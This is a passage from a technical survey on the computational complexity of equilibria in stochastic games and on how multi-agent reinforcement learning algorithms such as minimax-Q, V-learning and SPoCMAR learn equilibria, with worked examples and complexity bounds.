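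A stochastic game may not be a Markov potential game even if the rewards in each state have a potential. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states, in which player A gets 2 per step in the first state and player B gets 2 per step in the second. At each step both players choose 0 or 1. If their choices match, the state stays the same, and otherwise it changes. The rewards within a state do not depend on the actions, so a constant function is a potential for them. But the players want to be in different states, so the game is in effect matching pennies and has no deterministic stationary equilibrium. Every Markov potential game has such an equilibrium among the strategies that maximise Φ, so this game is not one.

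#### Climbing the potential

In independent gradient ascent, all players adjust their action probabilities at the same time. Each moves a small step in the direction that raises their own value fastest, and then makes the smallest correction that turns the result back into probabilities. In most games this can go round in circles. In a Markov potential game it finds an approximate equilibrium, for three reasons:

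1. A player's value and Φ differ only by an amount that the player's own strategy does not affect. Their slopes with respect to that strategy are therefore the same, and the separate steps add up to one step of gradient ascent on Φ.
2. The slope of Φ changes gradually, so a small enough step cannot lower Φ. Since Φ is bounded, it cannot keep rising by large amounts, and the steps must eventually become small.
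3. Where no small change raises Φ, no player can gain by a small change of strategy. Each player faces an MDP, and in an MDP a strategy that no small change improves is optimal, as long as play can start in every state.

Gradient ascent finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one, as the common-interest version of the example game shows. Suppose the players start with the same probability z of choosing Top and Left respectively. If z is above (5 − √17)/2 ≈ 0.438, small gradient steps lead to Top/Left, worth 2. If z is below that, they lead to Bottom/Right, worth 1. Exactly at that point the slope is zero and the players stay there, in a third equilibrium worth about 0.56.

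Leonardos and colleagues prove that an ε-approximate equilibrium appears within

16nγD²SA·Φₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

rounds, where n is the number of players, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions any player has, and Φₘₐₓ a bound on the potential. D is the largest factor by which any strategies can make a state more frequent than it is at the start. The bound grows with the number of players, not with the number of joint actions, though computing the slopes exactly can still require a sum over joint actions. With two players, ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, D = 10, Φₘₐₓ = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is about 6 × 10¹³ rounds, so it is a guarantee of polynomial growth and not a useful forecast.

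Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, later removed the explicit dependence on the number of states while keeping the 1/ε². Ordinary gradient ascent can be very slow because it barely changes behaviour in states that play rarely reaches. The natural policy gradient corrects for how often play reaches each state, and *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) found it faster in two experiments. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, proved that the method needs at most a constant times 1/ε rounds, the same order as for a single agent. Their analysis uses the suboptimality gap, which is how much better the best action is than the next best.

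None of these bounds is polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy. With 50 binary digits, for example, ε = 2⁻⁵⁰ and 1/ε² is 2¹⁰⁰. A faster method for all such games is unlikely, because *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) proves that finding a Nash equilibrium is CLS-hard in one-shot games where each pair of neighbours in a network shares a common payoff. The class CLS, for continuous local search, consists of exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS, such as finding a point where gradient ascent stops.

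### One player controls the transitions

In a single-controller game, every player's action may affect the rewards, but only one player's action affects the next state. The other players can ignore the future, since their actions don't affect it.

If such a game has two players and is zero-sum, a linear program solves it. As in the dual program for MDPs, let d(s, a) be the discounted amount of time that the controller spends taking action a in state s. The opponent sees how the controller randomises and picks the worst reply b in each state. The program chooses d and a number w(s) for each state, and maximises Σ w(s) subject to

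- w(s) ≤ Σ d(s, a) r(s, a, b), summed over a, for every state s and reply b, and
- Σ d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′, where μ(s′) is the probability of starting there.

In the second line, the time spent in s′ comes either from starting there or from moving there. Everything is linear because the opponent's reply does not appear in that line.

For example, suppose that in the earlier zero-sum game Top always continues and Bottom always ends the game, whatever the column player does. The rewards are still 1 for Top/Left and Bottom/Right and 0 otherwise, and γ is still 1/2. If t is the time spent on Top, the time spent on Bottom is 1 − t/2. The column player can hold the row player to the smaller of t and 1 − t/2, which is largest when t = 2/3. The value is therefore 2/3, which is rational, whereas it was the irrational number (√17 − 3)/2 when both players affected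 the transitions. The program gives exact values in polynomial time for any discount factor.

This advantage mostly disappears in general-sum games. Finding a Nash equilibrium is still PPAD-hard, because single-controller games trivially include games with one state that end after one step. Finding a stationary CCE looked more promising because a mediator can be useful in single-controller games, unlike in turn-based games, where it has nothing to coordinate and a stationary CCE is hard to find.

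Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players with two actions each, constant ε, and any fixed discount factor γ of at least 1/16. For the looser kind of equilibrium, their proof assumes the PCP conjecture for PPAD, which OpenAI has since proved.

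The construction stores each number of a circuit in the non-controller's action probabilities. The non-controller gets 1 for matching the controller's action, so the non-controller's probabilities have to follow the controller's. The controller cares mainly about which state comes next, and the transitions represent the gates. The resulting equilibria can be truly correlated. In one example, the mediator tells both players "0" with probability 4/5 and "1" with probability 1/5, so they always match. If they drew independently with the same probabilities, they would match only 68% of the time, and the non-controller would do better by always choosing 0.

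The problem becomes tractable if the mediator makes a single draw before play begins and gives each player a complete stationary strategy. The controller's payoff is linear in the times d(s, a), and for any fixed d the other players' payoffs are linear in their own strategies. Every player can therefore use a no-regret rule, an updating rule whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. After enough rounds, the mediator obtains an approximate CCE by picking a past round at random and assigning the strategies from that round. Unlike separate draws at each visit, a single draw can link the players' behaviour across states and visits. Farina and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to requiring a fresh draw at every visit.

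The problem is easier when the controller doesn't affect anyone's immediate reward. The other players compute a CCE in each state separately, and the controller then solves an MDP.

### Turn-based games with restricted rewards

Turn-based games are PPAD-hard in general, but *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) gives further conditions on the rewards under which a stationary Nash equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time. Such conditions must exclude gates like the one built earlier.

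They use two general facts about stochastic games. First, if a player changes their action in a single state, the change cannot help them from one starting state and hurt them from another. The change in the player's value equals the effect per visit to that state times the expected discounted number of visits, and only the number of visits depends on where play starts.

Second, one can replace a player who controls many states with several players who have the same rewards and control one state each. If none of these players can gain by changing their choice, the original player has no improving switch in any state and so is playing a best response. An equilibrium of the game with more players therefore gives an equilibrium of the original game.

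### Zero-sum games on networks

Zero-sum games with more than two players are usually no easier than general-sum games, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. A more useful way to generalise two-player zero-sum games is to place the players on a network, where each link is a two-player game between the players it joins. Each player uses the same action in all their games and receives the sum of the payoffs from them. The payoffs of all players always add up to zero.

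In a one-shot game of this kind, any CCE gives a Nash equilibrium in which each player randomises independently, with the same overall probabilities as in the CCE. If a player switches to a fixed action, their payoff depends on how often each neighbour takes each action, but not on how the neighbours' actions are correlated, so it is the same whether the others follow the CCE or play independently. In the CCE, each player gets at least as much as from the best switch, and so at least as much as under independent play. The payoffs add up to zero in both cases, so nobody can get strictly more in the CCE. Under independent play, every player therefore gets as much as the best switch would give. Since linear programming finds a CCE, it also finds a Nash equilibrium.

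*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) extends this to stochastic games. The argument still has to hold when the value of the next state is added to the payoffs, which limits the transitions a game can have. In each state, one player is picked at random, with probabilities that may depend on the state, and only that player's action affects the next state. This covers turn-based and single-controller games. In the paper's security example, attackers choose which internet addresses to attack and users choose which address to use, while the addresses become better protected over time.

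With this restriction, an ε-approximate CCE that depends only on the state and possibly the time gives a Nash equilibrium with error at most (n + 1)ε/(1 − γ) for n players. For ten players and γ = 0.9, this bound is 110ε. Backward induction can therefore compute a time-dependent Nash equilibrium in polynomial time by finding a CCE at each step and making the players' choices independent.

Fivos Kalogiannis and Ioannis Panageas, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023), show that the restriction on transitions is necessary. In their counterexample, two players' actions jointly determine the next state. When the players randomise independently, each using their own action probabilities from a certain coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), each gets −13/160, but one could get 0 by deviating. Independent play removes the correlation between their actions, which changes how likely each next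 state is.

Stationary equilibria remain hard to compute on most networks. Park and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary CCE with γ = 1/2 is PPAD-hard in general once the network contains a triangle or a chain of four players. A triangle is enough because it can represent any two-player turn-based game. In a state where player 2 moves, the link between players 1 and 2 carries player 1's reward, and the link between player 2 and a third player, who never acts, supplies the rest of player 2's reward. The same construction works in states where player 1 moves, with the roles of players 1 and 2 swapped.

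The only connected networks that contain neither shape are stars, in which one central player is linked to all the others and no other links exist. In a star of three or more players, only the central player can influence the transitions, because any player who does so must be linked to all the others. The outer players affect neither the state nor one another, so we can treat them as one opponent of the central player. The linear program for single-controller zero-sum games then finds a stationary equilibrium. Park and colleagues proved that fictitious play, in which players respond to the average of past behaviour, also converges to a stationary equilibrium on stars.

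The hardness proof for triangles requires two players who control different states. Farina and colleagues note that if one player controls every transition and every CCE gives a Nash equilibrium in the way described above, a form of gradient ascent finds a stationary equilibrium.

### A team against one adversary

In some games, a team of players with identical rewards faces a single adversary whose reward is the negative of the team's total. If the team could share secret random signals, this would be a two-player zero-sum game. Without those signals, the team can do worse, and the game may have no single value.

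Suppose two teammates and an adversary each choose heads or tails, and the team wins if the teammates match each other and the adversary does not match them. If the teammates share a coin toss that the adversary can't see, the team wins half the time. If all three toss separate coins, the team wins a quarter of the time, and this is the best Nash equilibrium for the team. All three choosing heads is also a Nash equilibrium, in which the team always loses, because a teammate who switches alone only breaks the match.

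*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis et al., 2022) gave the first algorithm that finds a stationary ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of such games in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. The adversary repeatedly plays a best response to the team, and each teammate takes a small gradient step against it. The team eventually reaches a strategy whose worst case can't be improved by any small change.

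The adversary's last best response may not form an equilibrium with the team's strategy. If the teammates toss coins in the example, always guessing heads is a best response, but then both teammates would prefer tails. The adversary has to randomise so that neither teammate gains by changing strategy. A linear program can find suitable probabilities with the team's strategy held fixed.

As with potential games, the method becomes slow if ε is very small. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that the problem is CLS-complete when ε is part of the input, even for one-shot games with two teammates and an adversary. The advantage also depends on there being only one adversary. According to *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026), finding a Nash equilibrium is CLS-hard if the team faces several independent adversaries.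 Whether the problem is also hard for constant ε and a constant number of players is open.

### Many interchangeable players

A hundred players who can each be in one of ten states have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of players in each state matters. Mean-field games go further and replace the other players with an infinite population whose distribution over states changes predictably and is unaffected by any one player.

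A mean-field equilibrium consists of a strategy and a sequence of population distributions. The strategy solves the MDP that a player faces when the distributions are fixed, and the distributions are the ones that arise when everybody uses the strategy. The natural way to look for an equilibrium is to guess the distributions, solve the MDP, compute the distributions that result, and repeat. Xin Guo and Laurière show that this process converges to the only equilibrium if the best response is unique and the loop is a contraction, but best responses tend to jump when the distributions change slightly.

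Suppose each player chooses between two roads. Road A gives a payoff of 1 minus the share of players on it, and road B gives 0.6 minus the share on it. If everyone is on A, B is better, and if everyone is on B, A is better, so the loop switches between the two forever. In equilibrium, 70% choose A and both roads give 0.3. This game has a potential, so we can find the equilibrium by maximising it instead. If p is the share on A, the potential is p + 0.6(1 − p) − ½(p² + (1 − p)²), which has its maximum at p = 0.7.

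#### How good the approximation is

In a game with N real players, each slightly affects the crowding. If everyone in the example chooses A with probability 0.7, a player can gain 0.12/N by always choosing A, which is 0.0012 with a hundred players. The error is usually larger because the actual shares fluctuate around their expected values by an amount of order 1/√N.

These fluctuations may grow over time. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) bounds the possible gain over H steps by a constant times H²(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)/√N, where L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply a difference between two population distributions. If the transitions do not depend on the population, L is at most 1 and the bound is at most of order H³/√N. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with H.

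They also construct a game with six states and two actions in which this growth occurs. In the mean-field solution, the population splits evenly between two sides every second step. With finitely many players, one side usually starts slightly larger, by about 1/√N, and the imbalance then grows about fivefold every two steps. With a million players, an imbalance of one in a thousand becomes complete within nine steps. From then on, the mean-field strategy loses a fixed amount per step. The approximation is therefore poor unless N is exponentially large in H, even though another simple strategy would do well.

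When a stationary mean-field equilibrium with discount factor γ is used in a game with N players, the error is at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N) if the population's changes never magnify differences. Without that condition, the error may shrink only as fast as N^(−log₂(1/γ)). With γ = 0.9, reducing the error tenfold can then require about four million times as many players, compared with a hundred times as many at the rate 1/√N.

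#### How hard the equilibrium is to find

Finding an equilibrium is still hard when a population replaces the individual players. Yardim and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete even with only two steps and transitions that do not depend on the population.

One of their proofs turns a two-player game into a mean-field game. Half the population starts as row players and half as column players. In the first step, each player chooses an action and moves to a state that records it. In the second, each player gets the average payoff of that action against the other half of the population. In equilibrium, the proportions of each half that choose each action form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. This proof makes the error ε part of the input, but the rewards can be linear in the population's distribution. Another proof covers more complicated rewards and an error of a constant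 divided by the number of states.

If the transitions depend on the population, a stationary equilibrium is hard to compute for a second reason. Even when everyone's strategy is fixed, finding a population distribution that stays the same is PPAD-complete. For an ordinary MDP with a fixed strategy, this only requires solving a system of linear equations.

The road example belongs to a tractable class of games with monotone rewards, where crowding makes a choice less attractive. Yardim and colleagues list convergence results for this class when the population does not affect the transitions, and a bound of order 1/ε² iterations for games with a concave potential. Other methods make the loop a contraction by adding a reward for randomising, which smooths the jumps in the best response. These methods quickly find the equilibrium of the modified game, but it differs from the original game's equilibrium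 by an amount that does not vanish.

The table lists the classes with their best general guarantees. "Polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the game written out in full, including its joint actions.

| Class | Equilibrium found | Running time | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with a full view of the state | Best joint strategy, stationary | Polynomial | Private observations (NEXP-complete) |
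| Markov potential game | Stationary ε-Nash | Order 1/ε² gradient steps, or 1/ε with the natural gradient | Exponentially small ε |
| One controller, two-player zero-sum | Exact stationary solution | Polynomial for any γ | General-sum rewards |
| One controller, general-sum | CCE with a single draw at the start | Polynomial in 1/ε | A fresh draw at every visit (PPAD-complete) |
| Turn-based with restricted rewards | Stationary Nash | Polynomial | Unrestricted rewards (PPAD-hard) |
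| Zero-sum network | Time-dependent Nash | Polynomial in the number of steps | Jointly controlled transitions, or stationary strategies on networks other than stars |
| Team against one adversary | Stationary ε-Nash | Polynomial in 1/ε | Exponentially small ε, or several adversaries |
| Mean-field game with a concave potential | ε-approximate mean-field equilibrium | Order 1/ε² iterations | General rewards (PPAD-complete), or transitions that magnify fluctuations |

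## Can players learn an equilibrium without knowing the game?

Most of the algorithms so far take the game's rewards and transition probabilities as input. Players who lack this information can still learn by playing, but they need samples as well as computation. Samples are the moves or whole episodes they must play before their strategies are good enough. Either requirement can be large when the other is small. Estimating what every joint action does takes little computation per move but may take a huge number of moves. Once the players have a good estimate of a general-sum game, they need no more samples to find a Nash equilibrium, but the computation is PPAD-hard.

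### Minimax-Q and a game of soccer

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought stochastic games into machine learning. Littman, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, recalls wanting to apply reinforcement learning to "sumo", a video game designed by David Ackley. The 1994 algorithm, minimax-Q, adapts Q-learning to two-player zero-sum games. The learner stores a value Q(s, a, b) for each state s, own action a and opponent's action b. After receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, it computes

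new Q(s, a, b) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a, b) + α · [ r + γV(s′) ],

where α is the learning rate. It then solves a linear program to find V(s), the value of the matrix game with entries Q(s, a, b). Ordinary Q-learning ignores b and takes a maximum over a instead. Nash-Q later used an equilibrium payoff in the same place.

Littman tested the method on a simple version of soccer. Two players on a four-by-five grid each choose to stand still or move in one of four directions, and their moves take effect in random order. A player who carries the ball into the other's square loses possession. A defender who can predict the attacker's moves can block forever, so the attacker has to randomise.

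Littman trained two players with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning, for a million steps each. In each pair, one player trained against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a learner of the same kind. Each trained player then faced a random opponent, a hand-written deterministic opponent, and a challenger that had used Q-learning to find that player's weaknesses. The table shows the percentage of games each trained player won.

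| Trained player | Random | Hand-written | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, practised against random moves | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, practised against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, practised against random moves | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, practised against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The last player appears to be the best until it plays its challenger. Q-learning produces deterministic strategies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Littman attributed the player's 76.3% against the hand-written opponent to luck, since it happened to have learned a defence that stopped that opponent.

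An optimal player would break even against any challenger, so minimax-Q had not converged after a million steps. The game has 760 states, defined by the players' positions and who has the ball, with 25 pairs of actions in each. A million steps update each of the 19,000 Q-values about 53 times on average, and far fewer times in rare positions.

### Why joint actions need so much data

Each extra player multiplies the number of joint actions. Suppose ten players have ten actions each, and only one of the 10¹⁰ joint actions gives everybody a reward. Any algorithm needs about five billion tries on average to find it, so no algorithm can estimate the whole game with much less data.

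Players can reach an equilibrium without finding the hidden reward, because at almost every joint action other than the rewarded one, no player can get the reward by changing only their own action. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), only deviations by a single player matter, and each player can test theirs by trying their own ten actions.

### V-learning

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to remove the exponential dependence on the number of players. Its games last H steps, have S states, and give rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Each player learns separately and sees only the state and their own actions and rewards.

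A player stores an estimate V(h, s) of what state s is worth at step h, which starts at the highest total still possible. To choose actions, the player runs a separate bandit algorithm for each state and step. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of A actions, sees only the payoff of the action it picked, and gradually shifts towards actions that have paid well. At step h in state s, the player does the following:

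1. Draw an action from the current probabilities for this state and step, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. If this is visit number t, replace V(h, s) by (1 − αₜ) · V(h, s) + αₜ · [ r + V(h + 1, s′) + βₜ ], where αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t), and cap the result at the highest total still possible. The bonus βₜ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t and keeps estimates high for states that the player has rarely visited.
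3. Give the bandit algorithm r + V(h + 1, s′) as the payoff of the chosen action, so that it can update the probabilities.

After t rounds, a good bandit algorithm choosing among A actions has earned at most about √(At) less than the best fixed action would have, even if an adversary chose the payoffs. Its average shortfall per round therefore falls below δ after about A/δ² rounds. This guarantee covers payoffs that change because the other players are learning too, so a player doesn't need to know how many others there are or what they did. Each episode gives every player a sample at the same time, so the player with the most actions determines how long learning takes. If A is that player's number of actions, V-learning finds an ε-approximate CCE within about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

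Only the power of H could still be improved. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021), Mao and Başar consider games in which only one player has a choice. Learning an equilibrium in such a game means solving an unknown MDP, which takes at least about H³SA/ε² episodes.

With two players, avoiding joint actions does not always give a lower bound on the number of episodes needed. Jin and colleagues cite a method for zero-sum games that estimates the whole game and needs about H³SA₁A₂/ε² episodes, where the players have A₁ and A₂ actions. This bound is lower than V-learning's if the smaller of A₁ and A₂ is below H².

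### Replaying the past

In a two-player zero-sum game, V-learning outputs an approximate Nash equilibrium. With more players or payoffs that are not zero-sum, it outputs a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the players need a shared random seed to play it. They first use the seed to pick a past episode k at random. At each step, they randomly pick one of the visits to the current state at that step before episode k, favouring recent ones. Each player acts with the probabilities they were using at that visit. The episode of that visit becomes k for the next step.

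They have to go back in time because, at any past visit, a player judged actions using the estimate V(h + 1, s′) from that time, which reflected how everyone had behaved in s′ until then. The estimate is accurate only if the players now continue in the same way. Since k depends on the states visited so far, the strategy depends on history, and the players may behave differently in the same state depending on how they reached it.

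In two-player zero-sum games, each state has only one equilibrium value, and V-learning's estimates approach it from above. Jin and colleagues therefore also give a version of V-learning in which the estimates never rise. The strategies it learns depend only on the current state and step.

### SPoCMAR

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, who proved the hardness result for stationary equilibria discussed earlier, also developed SPoCMAR, an algorithm that learns a simpler CCE in general-sum games. It outputs a joint distribution over actions for each state and step, so the players can ignore the rest of the history.

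The idea is to learn backwards. If the values at step h + 1 stay fixed while the players learn at step h, they don't need to recall which estimate they were using. But they can practise in a state at step h only if they can get there, and in a backward pass they haven't yet learned how to act at the earlier steps. SPoCMAR therefore keeps a collection of strategies from earlier passes that reach particular states. Each pass works as follows:

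1. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1, restart the bandit algorithms for step h. The players use each strategy in the collection, and one that acts at random, to play the first h − 1 steps, and then use the bandit algorithms at step h.
2. For each state that the collection can reach at step h, record how often the players chose each joint action, and use the average payoff as the state's value. Give every other state the highest total still possible, which makes the players try to reach it.
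3. Play the resulting strategy for a number of episodes. If it reaches any new state and step often enough, add it to the collection and start another pass. Otherwise, stop and output it.

The algorithm makes at most HS + 1 passes, because every pass except the last reaches a new pair of step and state. When it stops, the players rarely reach the states with inflated values, so those values barely affect their expected payoffs. The inflation also can't make a profitable deviation look unprofitable, because it overstates what a deviating player could get in those states.

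Daskalakis and colleagues bound the number of episodes by about H¹⁰S³A/ε³. The players need shared randomness both during and after learning, because they replay joint distributions to reach the states where they practise. The table compares the bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The example has ten players with ten actions each, ten states, ten steps and ε = 1.

| Method | CCE strategy depends on | Episodes | Example |
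|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the whole game | state and step | H⁴S²A₁A₂⋯Aₙ/ε² | 10¹⁶ |
| V-learning | history | H⁵SA/ε² | 10⁷ |
| SPoCMAR | state and step | H¹⁰S³A/ε³ | 10¹⁴ |
| Lower bound for any method | anything | H³SA/ε² | 10⁵ |

### More recent bounds

Farina and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that later work had reduced SPoCMAR's 1/ε³ to 1/ε², but that the optimal bound for this kind of CCE was still unclear. The problem is easier with a simulator that players can start in any state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm, Q-FTRL, whose sample bound grows with the sum of the players' numbers of actions. For two-player zero-sum games, this bound is the best possible.

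Without a simulator, progress has been slower. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a two-player algorithm whose bound grows more slowly with H than V-learning's. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) studies games in which a player's reward depends on the others only through an aggregate of their actions. Even with this structure, its bound is still H⁵SA/ε².

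Other work counts rounds of strategy updates instead of samples. In *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, Yorulmaz and Basar (2025) proved that the distance from a CCE can shrink at a rate of log T/T over T rounds, improving on the previous best rate of log⁵ T/T.

### Independent learners in zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, players can learn good stationary strategies without a shared seed. But if both simply follow the gradient of their own payoff at the same speed, they can circle the equilibrium forever, as in matching pennies.

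Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by making one player learn much more slowly than the other. The fast player then stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect improves their worst-case payoff. As in Markov potential games, neither player gets stuck at a bad local optimum, because a player whose opponent's policy is fixed faces an MDP.

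The number of episodes is polynomial in 1/ε, the size of the game, the inverse of the smallest stopping probability, and a measure of how hard some states are to reach. It was the first such guarantee for independent policy gradients in these games, but it has limits:

- It covers only the slow player, whose strategies are within ε of optimal on average over the episodes. The fast player may just be exploiting the slow player's latest strategy. To find good strategies for both, they have to repeat the process with the roles swapped.
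- The players must agree in advance who will be slow.
- The step sizes are proportional to ε^10.5 and ε⁶. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the slow player's step is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, so changing a probability substantially would take tens of billions of episodes.

*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method in which both players follow the same rule and need not know that they have an opponent. Each player estimates the payoff q(s, a) of each of their own actions, given how the opponent is currently playing, and the value v(s) of each state, which they update more slowly. A player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ), where the "temperature" τ controls how much they randomise.

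Because v changes slowly, each state behaves for a while like a fixed zero-sum matrix game, and the players' choices settle near its equilibrium. The slow updates of v then act like rounds of Shapley's value iteration. Sayin and colleagues proved that if τ falls to zero slowly enough and every state can be reached from every other, whatever the players do, the values converge to the equilibrium values with probability 1. The players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium. If one player instead settles on a stationary strategy that gives every action some probability, the other learns a best response.

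The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the required cooling can be extremely slow. One of the paper's simulations used five states and γ = 0.6, and τ started at 0.07. Under its cooling formula, τ would halve only after about 10⁹⁸ visits to a state. The estimates still came close to the equilibrium values because 0.07 was already small.

### Low regret against any opponent

A player's regret is how much more they could have earned over all episodes by using the best single strategy against the same opponent play. In a repeated normal-form game, efficient no-regret rules keep average regret close to zero against any opponent. In general stochastic games, low regret for every player would give an approximate CCE, as in single-controller games, but low regret is much harder to achieve.

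Suppose the opponent has a secret password of 30 binary moves and rewards the player at the end of an episode only if the player has entered it. With no clues, the player needs about 500 million episodes on average to find the password, and has high regret until then because the best strategy in hindsight enters it every time. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) cites proofs that achieving low regret against an arbitrary opponent is intractable in both samples and computation. If opponents reveal their full strategies after each episode, some algorithms achieve low regret compared with a restricted set of alternative strategies, but they require too much computation.

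### Low regret when everyone cooperates

A more modest goal is an algorithm that gives every player low regret when all of them use it. Foster and colleagues proved that this is impossible in polynomial time even for two players, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. This version of the theorem covers algorithms whose strategies in each episode depend only on the state and the step, and whose average regret must be below a small inverse power of the game's size. The result holds even if the algorithm knows the game and chooses both players' strategies centrally, as long as the players randomise independently.

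This is difficult because the alternative strategies may use history. Suppose two players play ten rounds of matching pennies per episode, and the column player shows heads throughout odd episodes and tails throughout even ones. The row player, who wins when the coins match, wins an average of five rounds per episode with any strategy that ignores history, but an average of 9.5 by copying the column player's first move from the second round on.

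The proof applies the same trick to an arbitrary two-player normal-form game, which the players repeat many times in each episode. Suppose an algorithm produces T pairs of strategies with low regret for both players.

1. Pick one of the T pairs at random and let a player deviate. The deviating player knows the list but not which pair is in use.
2. The player gives every pair on the list a weight, and after each round multiplies it by the probability that the pair gave to the opponent's actual move. The weighted average predicts the next move. It can be wrong by more than ε in only about log T/ε² rounds, because bad predictions quickly reduce the weight of the wrong pairs.
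3. In the remaining rounds, the player uses a best response to the prediction. If the two players' probabilities were usually far from a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, at least one of them would gain a lot by deviating in this way, which would contradict low regret.
4. Some pair must therefore contain an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, in some state and round. If T is polynomial, trying every possibility finds it in polynomial time, and that problem is PPAD-hard.

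If strategies may depend on history, step 3 can fail, because the opponent may notice the deviation and punish it. Foster and colleagues deal with this by adding a third player, the "kibitzer", who recommends an action to one of the others. The kibitzer's payoff is whatever that player would gain by taking the advice, and the same amount is subtracted from that player's payoff. The other players can't punish the kibitzer, who can always avoid a loss by recommending a best response. Finding low-regret strategies for three players is therefore also hard, assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve PPAD-hard problems in polynomial time. The two-player case with history-dependent strategies remains open, and Littman and Stone's polynomial-time algorithm for repeated games rules out the simplest way of extending the proof to it.

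With many players, data is also an obstacle. Foster and colleagues proved that if m players don't know the game, some games require 2^(Ω(m)) queries even with unlimited computing power. This does not contradict V-learning, which finds a CCE efficiently but does not give its players low regret while they learn. The CCE it outputs is a mixture of independent strategies, but the known way to write it out uses exponentially many of them.

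Low regret is easy to achieve again if the players share a random seed. They can run V-learning for the first T^(2/3) of T episodes and play its output for the rest, which keeps total regret on the order of T^(2/3). If T is a million, the learning phase lasts ten thousand episodes.

Another way to avoid the difficulty is to measure regret only against strategies that depend on the state and the step. In 2022 Liad Erez and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that limits this regret to the order of T^(3/4) when every player uses it, but the players must know the game. For discounted games, Farina and colleagues list as open whether players can learn efficiently with stationary strategies while keeping regret low against every fixed stationary strategy.

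## How are equilibria computed in practice?

Hardness results describe the worst case, and many games people want to solve are far from it. Engineers who verify systems mostly use the classical algorithms for zero-sum games. Economists look for stationary equilibria of general-sum games, and AI researchers train neural networks on games too large to write out.

### When to stop value iteration

PRISM-games is a widely used program for verifying systems modelled as stochastic games. For simple stochastic games (SSGs), it long offered only value iteration, and stopped once a round of updates barely changed the estimates. Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues point out in *Value iteration for simple stochastic games* (2022) that this stopping rule can give arbitrarily wrong answers. Suppose a state leads to the target with probability 10⁻⁷ and otherwise back to itself. Its value is 1, because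 play eventually reaches the target. But the first round raises the estimate from 0 to only 10⁻⁷, so a program that stops when changes fall below 10⁻⁶ reports a value of almost 0.

In a discounted game, the size of the last change in the estimates bounds the remaining error. Simple stochastic games have no discount factor, so this bound doesn't hold. Eisentraut and colleagues therefore compute a second list of estimates that starts at 1 and approaches the true values from above. When the two lists differ by less than ε in every state, both are within ε of the true values.

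The upper estimates can get stuck, however. In one of their examples, Min's only move from state p leads to state q. At q, Max can return to p or take a gamble that wins, loses or stays at q with probability 1/3 each. Both states are worth 1/2. The lower estimates for q rise through 1/3, 4/9 and 13/27, but the upper estimates for both states stay at 1, because returning to p appears to be Max's best move at q, and the estimate for p is in turn copied from q.

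The remedy is to find such loops and lower their upper estimates to the value of Max's best exit. Here this gives upper estimates of 2/3, 5/9, 14/27 and so on, which converge to 1/2. With a single agent, one can merge the states of a loop in advance. In a game, states in the same loop may have different values because the opponent controls some of the exits, so the algorithm has to group states provisionally, using the current lower estimates. The extra work usually adds little to the running time.

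### Three algorithms on the same benchmarks

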